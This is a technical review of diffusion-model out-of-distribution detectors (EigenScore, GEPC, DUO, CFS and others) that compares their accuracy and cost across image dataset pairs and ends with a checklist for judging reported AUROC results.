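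Computing the full derivative matrix would be far too expensive, so the detector finds the leading directions by repeated trial. It nudges the noised image a small distance forwards and backwards along a direction v and uses the change in the reconstruction as the next direction:

v_new ≈ [x̂(x_t + cv) − x̂(x_t − cv)] / 2c

where c is a small number. After each round, it makes the directions perpendicular to one another so that they don't all converge on the same one. Every update needs two passes per direction, and the detector repeats the whole search for each noise draw and noise level. In the benchmark for DUO this came to 7,000 passes and 9.48 seconds per image.

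Much of this computation may be unnecessary. Using five noise draws instead of 20 lowered the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832, and keeping one eigenvalue instead of three raised it to 0.840. If both changes work together, they would cut the computation by a factor of about 12. Using ten noise levels instead of five lowered the AUROC to 0.808.

### Consistency under flips, rotations and shifts

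If mirrored photographs are as common in the training data as the originals, the log-density gradient of a mirrored image should be the mirror image of the original's gradient. Training pushes the network's output toward this symmetry on inputs like the training data, but not on other inputs. GEPC measures how far the output departs from the symmetry.

The detector adds noise to the image, transforms the noised image with an operation g, runs the network, and undoes the transformation on the output. It then compares this with the output for the untransformed image:

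r = g⁻¹ ε_θ(g x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)

Rouzoumka and colleagues average the squared size of r over seven operations and divide by the squared size of the predicted noise. The operations are two flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, one-pixel shifts in two directions, and the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. With two noise levels, this takes 16 passes, two of which are redundant because the identity repeats the pass on the untransformed image.

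This measurement uses neither the true noise nor the clean image, so it can detect an input whose reconstruction error is normal. It also gives a value for each part of the image, which helps locate an anomaly. In a test on radar images of the sea, the largest values appeared on ships and their wakes, although the network was trained only on LSUN, a collection of ordinary photographs.

The explanation for why the method works is incomplete, because in-distribution inputs sometimes have a larger inconsistency than out-of-distribution ones. In one ablation, Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore reported the higher of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. Their final detector avoids this by fitting a density to the in-distribution values and flagging inputs whose values are unusually high or low. The method also needs operations that match symmetries in the data, and it may do worse on data without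 such symmetries.

Measuring at more noise levels doesn't always improve detection. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.870 with one noise level, 0.841 with two and 0.769 with four.

### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO combines the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features. EigenScore measures how the final reconstruction responds to small changes in the noised image. Javid and colleagues instead measure the response at an intermediate layer, because later layers can weaken or cancel it.

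One of their examples shows how a feature's sensitivity can separate ID from OOD inputs even when its value can't. Suppose the input x is uniform between 0 and 1 for ID data and between 2 and 2.5 for OOD data, and a feature equals x on the first interval and 2(x − 2) on the second. The feature is then uniform between 0 and 1 for both kinds of input, so its value can't separate them. But its slope is 1 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, which separates them perfectly.

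DUO estimates the sensitivity by changing the noised image slightly in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, and recording how the features change. It then sums the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. This takes 64 passes per noise level, or 192 for the three levels it uses. The reconstruction error needs one pass at each of five levels, which brings the total to 197.

DUO standardises both measurements on ID data and takes a weighted average. The benefit depends on how the two vary together. Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the average shifts of the error and the sensitivity on OOD inputs, in ID standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation on ID inputs. The best separation d that any weighting can achieve satisfies

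d² = Δ_J² + (Δ_R − ρΔ_J)² / (1 − ρ²)

With Δ_J = 2, Δ_R = 1 and no correlation, d is 2.24, compared with 2 for the sensitivity alone. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.94. If the correlation ρ is 0.5 instead, the second term is zero and the error adds nothing, even though it can detect out-of-distribution inputs by itself.

The builder doesn't know the real shifts, so DUO estimates them by rotating and flipping ID images. This gives the error a weight of 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA. The results below show the error alone, the sensitivity alone and the combination:

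| ID set | OOD set | Error | Sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Average, all 12 pairs | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The combination improves the average because the two measurements tend to fail on different pairs. It can still be worse than one measurement alone, as in both CIFAR-100 rows. Under the CIFAR models, the rotated and flipped images had slightly higher errors than the originals, so they did not indicate that SVHN images would have much lower errors.

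### Diffusion models trained on another network's features

Another approach is to train the diffusion model on a classifier's internal representations instead of pixels. A classifier discards much of the fine detail that dominates the variational bound and keeps what helps it distinguish its classes. A change in content can therefore cause a large error in feature space even if it would barely change the pixel error. The diffusion model can also be much smaller, so each pass takes less computation.

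Changing the input space doesn't by itself make the likelihood a good detector. Järve and colleagues computed the exact likelihood in feature space, and it performed close to chance on ImageNet-200. Their class-based detector did much better with the same diffusion model, so the features alone don't explain its success.

One reason the likelihood is a weak score may be that a feature representation is just another encoding of the image. Changing the encoding changes the density but doesn't ensure that unfamiliar images get a low one. A detector can also fail to distinguish two unfamiliar images if the classifier's features don't capture the differences between them. Such a detector also requires a suitable classifier, and usually labels to train it, so its AUROC isn't fairly comparable with those of unsupervised detectors.

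### Accuracy and cost on 12 dataset pairs

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with other detectors on every ordered pair of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, using 500 ID and 500 OOD test images per pair. They measured the time per image on an A100 GPU. DUO's settings determine the number of passes for each of its two parts.

| Detector | Average AUROC | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Passes per image | Seconds per image |
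|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.480 | Not given | Not given |
| Reconstruction error, five levels | 0.704 | 0.524 | 5 | Not given |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.446 | Not given | Not given |
| LMD (inpainting) | 0.771 | 0.569 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.427 | 16 | 0.15 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.462 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.642 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
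| DUO, sensitivity only | 0.856 | 0.633 | 192 | Not given |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.657 | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO has the highest average and takes about as long as DiffPath, even though it uses almost 20 times as many passes. Its passes are independent, so the processor can run them together, while each step of DiffPath depends on the one before. This advantage would shrink with many images to process, because the processor could then run DiffPath on large batches. In that case, the number of passes is the better guide to computing time.

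The benchmark doesn't include multiscale score matching, the strongest diffusion-based method in the comparison by Rouzoumka and colleagues. On the nine pairs shared by the two comparisons, DUO averages 0.969, against 0.928 for multiscale score matching in the other paper. But the two figures come from different diffusion models, so a direct comparison is needed to show how much the additional 187 passes help.

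Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on CIFAR-100 remains hard for every detector. DUO reaches only 0.657, and no other published detector in the comparison except EigenScore exceeds 0.569. The reverse pair is much easier for the two best detectors, DUO (0.876) and EigenScore (0.880). A likely reason for the difference is that CIFAR-100 covers a wider range of objects, so a model trained on it learns to denoise most of what CIFAR-10 contains.

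A similar problem appears outside images. When Javid and colleagues tested DUO on recorded movements of simulated robots, it separated random movements from familiar ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 where the familiar data already contained movements like the OOD ones.

The best detector also varies between pairs. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.887 and DUO only 0.544. DiffPath had an unusual advantage because its diffusion model was trained on CelebA, the OOD set. But with the same model, DiffPath scored only 0.328 for SVHN against CelebA, so training on the OOD set can also make detection worse.

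DUO's lead is larger on bigger images. With a model trained on 256×256 photographs of faces, it averaged 0.999 against animal faces and microscope images, compared with 0.826 for GEPC and 0.716 for EigenScore. In this test, DUO used eight random directions instead of 32, which reduced the number of passes to 53.

### When the extra passes are worth it

Further measurements add little if the single error already works for the shifts that matter, so the first step is to check that. When SVHN was the familiar set, the reconstruction error alone had AUROCs between 0.993 and 1.000, so DUO's other 192 passes could improve almost nothing. Those passes help most when the familiar images are more complex than the likely OOD images, as with CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

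If the error alone doesn't detect enough, it makes sense to start with measurements that take about ten passes. Recording the errors or gradient norms at several noise levels and modelling them together needs no new code inside the network. GEPC takes about as many passes and is a reasonable choice if the location of the anomaly matters. DUO is worth trying next if these miss important shifts and the builder can access the network's internal layers.

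The older reconstruction methods and the published form of EigenScore are harder to justify. At the measured speeds for single images, 10,000 images would take about 47 minutes with DUO, 10 hours with DDPM-OOD, 26 hours with EigenScore and 22 days with LMD. DDPM-OOD beat the full DUO detector on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.870 compared with 0.839, but DUO's sensitivity measurement alone reached 0.899 on that pair with fewer passes.

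A builder can estimate the benefit of a further measurement before adopting it. The formula for combining two measurements uses their correlation ρ on held-out ID inputs and how much each shifts (Δ) on altered inputs that stand in for OOD data. The error R adds little to the sensitivity if Δ_R is close to ρΔ_J, as does J if Δ_J is close to ρΔ_R. The stand-ins should include images simpler than the training data, because DUO's rotations and flips didn't reveal the inversion on SVHN.

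If a fast test selects the inputs that go on to DUO, it should be two-sided. A one-sided test on the error would classify most simple unfamiliar images as normal and never pass them to DUO.

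## Checking a reported detection result

Published AUROCs for the same method on the same two image sets can range from near-perfect detection to a badly inverted ranking, as they do for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measured 0.091 with the negative of the variational bound as the anomaly score. Javid and colleagues list 0.545 for a diffusion model's negative log-likelihood, and Goodier and Campbell report 0.941 for their weighted total loss. Barkley and colleagues also list 0.091, but they copied it from Heng and colleagues, so it isn't a second measurement.

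Other methods disagree on this pair too:

| Method, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Goodier and Campbell | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood, bound or total loss | 0.941 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| DDPM-OOD (full reconstructions) | Not given | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD (inpainting) | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| DiffPath | Not given | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0.760 |

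WAIC averages the log-likelihoods from several models and subtracts a penalty for how much they differ. The models here aren't diffusion models, so the problem isn't specific to diffusion models.

### Tracing the differences

Three possible causes can be ruled out for this pair. Both sets already contain 32×32 images, so resizing isn't responsible. All three papers score single images, so batch size isn't responsible either. With 500 or more images on each side, sampling error is at most about 0.02, which is far too small to be the cause.

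The loss and its weighting differ, but this is unlikely to explain 0.941. Goodier and Campbell's curves show a lower average loss on SVHN at every noise level, so any sum with positive weights would also be lower on average. A reversed sign remains the most likely explanation, though unproven, because it would turn 0.941 into 0.059, close to Heng and colleagues' 0.091.

The 0.545 is harder to trace. Javid and colleagues trained their own networks with a different recipe from that of the public CIFAR-10 model Heng and colleagues used, and they don't explain in their description of the baselines how they calculated the likelihood. Both papers also test input complexity, a score that subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. The subtraction raises the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921 in the results of Heng and colleagues, but changes it by no more than 0.02 on any of 12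 pairs in those of Javid and colleagues.

Compressed size therefore hardly affects their ranking. This could happen if the likelihood estimates contained a lot of random error, or if the likelihoods and compressed sizes were in mismatched units. Random error pulls an AUROC towards 0.5. That fits the results for SVHN against CelebA, where Heng and colleagues report 0.999 and Javid and colleagues report 0.636. But random error shouldn't move an AUROC from one side of 0.5 to well past it on the other, and for CelebA against SVHN, Heng and colleagues report 0.105 and Javid and colleagues report 0.753. Something else must differ as well, possibly the trained models.

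For DDPM-OOD, both groups say they used official code where possible, which again points to the trained model or the settings. Heng and colleagues show that training data can matter this much for their own detector, DiffPath, whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.939 with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.742 with one trained on SVHN. Neither paper reports the same test for DDPM-OOD, so training data is a plausible but unproven explanation there.

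### Settings chosen on OOD data

Choosing a detector's settings by their AUROC on OOD images leaks information about those images into the detector. Javid and colleagues tested how much this can matter. In the standard version of their detector, DUO, they choose the network layer and noise levels from ID data. In a diagnostic version, they used one auxiliary OOD set to help choose them: CelebA for the models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and CIFAR-10 for the model trained on CelebA.

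The average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, but splitting the 12 pairs by whether the auxiliary set was also the OOD test set shows where the gain came from:

| Pairs | Settings from ID data | Settings from auxiliary OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary set is also the test set (4 pairs) | 0.853 | 0.928 |
| Auxiliary set differs from the test set (8 pairs) | 0.918 | 0.917 |

All of the gain comes from the four pairs that share an OOD set. The auxiliary images were already separate from the test images, so holding out some OOD images for validation doesn't prevent this kind of leakage. The validation images need to come from a different dataset.

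The choice of trained model is also a setting. Heng and colleagues tried DiffPath with models trained on four image sets, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.931. The best result came from the model trained on CelebA, which is also one of the test sets. Barkley and colleagues chose their noise levels from ID data alone, but they adopted the same CelebA model partly because it had done well in earlier OOD tests. A paper's reported performance can therefore depend on a choice that other researchers made using OOD results.

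### Sampling error

A test with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images compares a million pairs, but these pairs aren't independent, because each image appears in 1,000 of them. With n images on each side, a common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A is

√( [A/(2−A) + 2A²/(1+A) − 2A²] / n )

For A = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the bracket is 0.0254 and the standard error is about 0.005.

Goodier and Campbell tested their complexity-corrected ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using 1,000 images from each dataset. As the cut-off k fell from T/2 to T/20, the AUROC was 0.964, 0.958, 0.955, 0.960 and 0.947. If the errors were independent, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 0.007, so the gaps between the first four results could easily be due to chance. The best result is 0.007 above the average of the five, but chance alone would put it about 0.006 above the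 average if all five settings were equally good.

A paired comparison can detect smaller differences because scoring the same images under both settings cancels part of the error. One way to make this comparison is to resample the test images many times with replacement, recalculate both AUROCs on each resample, and measure how much their difference varies.

Javid and colleagues used 500 images on each side, which gives a standard error of about 0.011 for an AUROC of 0.88. Their results for EigenScore (0.880) and DUO (0.876) on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 are therefore effectively tied. On the reverse pair, DUO's lead of 0.015 is also smaller than one standard error.

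These calculations account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the model or drawing new noise can change the result by more. Dauncey and colleagues' averages changed by up to 0.05 in a repeat run, even though each was taken over 20 pairs.

### Comparing detectors on the same trained model

A detector can appear better simply because it uses a better model. To remove this advantage, *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, May 2026) compares detectors on the same trained network, with the same preprocessing and data splits. It also matches noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio instead of step number, and counts the network passes per image.

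The comparison covers two kinds of diffusion network, improved diffusion and EDM, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CelebA. The table gives the average AUROC over 12 dataset pairs.

| Detector | Passes | CIFAR-10, improved | CIFAR-10, EDM | CelebA, improved | CelebA, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Multiscale score matching | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
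| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

CFS is the group's new detector. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once, and records the activations of two internal layers. The anomaly score measures how far the mean and spread of each channel are from their usual values on in-distribution data. A version that records only one layer did almost as well, with averages between 0.886 and 0.919.

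The choice of model has a large effect on some detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, switching from improved diffusion to EDM raises GEPC's result by 0.158. Switching the training set to CelebA raises the result of multiscale score matching by 0.089 on one kind of network and lowers it by 0.006 on the other. CFS ranks first and DDPM-OOD last with all four models.

However, each column uses a single model for all three ID sets, so most of the tests use a model that never trained on the ID data. This disadvantages detectors such as DDPM-OOD, which assume that the model reconstructs ID images well. Heng and colleagues tested the same 12 pairs and found averages of 0.945 for multiscale score matching and 0.746 for DDPM-OOD, both designed to use a separate model for each ID set. The lower figures in the table show how well these detectors work with a shared model, rather than as designed.

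A repeat of the comparison by another group would also be useful, since Rouzoumka and colleagues adapted the competing detectors themselves. CFS leads by at least 0.027 in all four columns and by more than 0.09 in three of them, so small implementation differences probably don't explain its overall lead.

### Results in both directions

A method can look excellent in one direction and fail in the other. These are the results of Heng and colleagues for the negative log-likelihood and for input complexity:

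| ID set | OOD set | Negative log-likelihood | Input complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.028 |

Correcting for complexity solves the problem in the first and third rows but creates it in the other two, which test the opposite direction. The first and third rows alone would therefore make the correction look like a complete solution. Goodier and Campbell tested their ratio only where the OOD images are the simpler ones, so their results can't rule out the same failure.

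An average over many pairs can also be high when a method does poorly on one of them. Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore also report the lowest AUROC for each ID set, averaged over the three ID sets. With the EDM network trained on CIFAR-10, this average is 0.814 for CFS and 0.689 for multiscale score matching, compared with overall averages of 0.916 and 0.796.

Batch results shouldn't be compared with single-image results either, because batches are easier to tell apart.

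### Blur from resizing

A detector can sometimes separate two datasets by how their images were resized instead of by what they show. Heng and colleagues found this with a model that takes 64×64 images. Enlarging a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image to that size blurs it, while shrinking a larger CelebA photograph doesn't, so the detector can use blur to tell the two sets apart.

The fix is to shrink the larger images to 32×32 and then enlarge both sets to 64×64. This lowered DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.999 to 0.502. The average over all 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850, while the AUROCs for pairs with the same original resolution didn't change.

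Image sets can also differ in compression, cropping or colour processing, so matching the resizing doesn't remove every such clue. A simple control is to process some ID images the same way as the OOD images. If their anomaly scores rise sharply, the detector is responding at least partly to the processing.

An untrained network is another useful control, since any separation it achieves can't come from training. In the tests of Heng and colleagues, DiffPath with an untrained network had an average AUROC of 0.501, but scored 0.693 for SVHN against CIFAR-100 and 0.310 for CIFAR-10 against textures. Some separation on individual pairs can therefore occur even when the average is at chance level.

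### Objections to the task itself

Even in a carefully run test, a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector will work on other OOD distributions. Lily Zhang and colleagues showed that no test on a single input works against every OOD distribution. For any detector, for example, the OOD distribution could be the half of the ID data with the lowest anomaly scores. This distribution differs from the full ID data, but the detector's AUROC on it is only 0.25.

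Dauncey and colleagues require OOD data to be semantically dissimilar, which excludes this example because every input in it is an ordinary ID image. But someone then has to decide which differences count as semantic, and unlabelled training images don't provide enough information to do so. A large batch would reveal the shift in the example, since all its scores would fall in the lower half of the usual range.

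A detector that does well on one kind of OOD data may fail on another. One version of DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.965 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the one-number form of the detector scored exactly 0.500 when the OOD images were colour negatives of CIFAR-10 images. That form measures only the size of the network's outputs, and inverting the colours mainly reverses their sign. A version with six measurements, some of which keep the sign, reached 0.994.

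In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors trained only on ID data measure something other than whether an input is OOD. A classifier's uncertainty, for example, can be high on a difficult ID image and low on an unfamiliar object. The noise-prediction error has a similar problem because it also depends on how hard an image is to denoise.

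I think this objection is right about what these scores measure, but it doesn't make them useless.

A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution can still separate the inputs that matter in a particular application, but only tests on such inputs can show whether it does. Barkley and colleagues suggest training on a broad dataset alongside the in-distribution data, which would give the model some information about what is outside the in-distribution set.

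Some dataset pairs may not have a correct answer at all, as Dauncey and colleagues suspect of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32. If a fraction π of the OOD test images are indistinguishable from ID images, even a perfect detector can only reach an AUROC of

1 − π/2

With 60% overlap, the limit is 0.70. A low AUROC on such a pair could therefore reflect the data more than the detector.

The overlap between two datasets also depends on which one the model was trained on. ImageNet32 contains many dogs, so a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog is barely out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet32. An ImageNet32 photograph of a piano is out-of-distribution for a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has no piano class. Checking a sample of the OOD images by hand would give a rough estimate of the overlap.

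### A checklist

1. **Source:** Did the researchers measure each figure themselves, or copy it from another paper?
2. **Model:** Do all the detectors use the same trained model, and does that suit how each one is meant to work?
3. **Settings:** Did OOD results influence any choice, including the noise level, the network layer or the trained model?
4. **Sign:** Does the AUROC agree with the plotted scores or losses?
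5. **Pairs:** Are there separate results for every pair, in both directions?
6. **Batch size:** Does the test score single images or batches?
7. **Processing:** Did the ID and OOD images go through the same resizing and compression?
8. **Uncertainty:** Is the difference larger than the sampling error and the variation between repeat runs?
9. **Task:** Would a person agree that the OOD images are unlike the training data, and do they resemble the inputs the detector will face in use?
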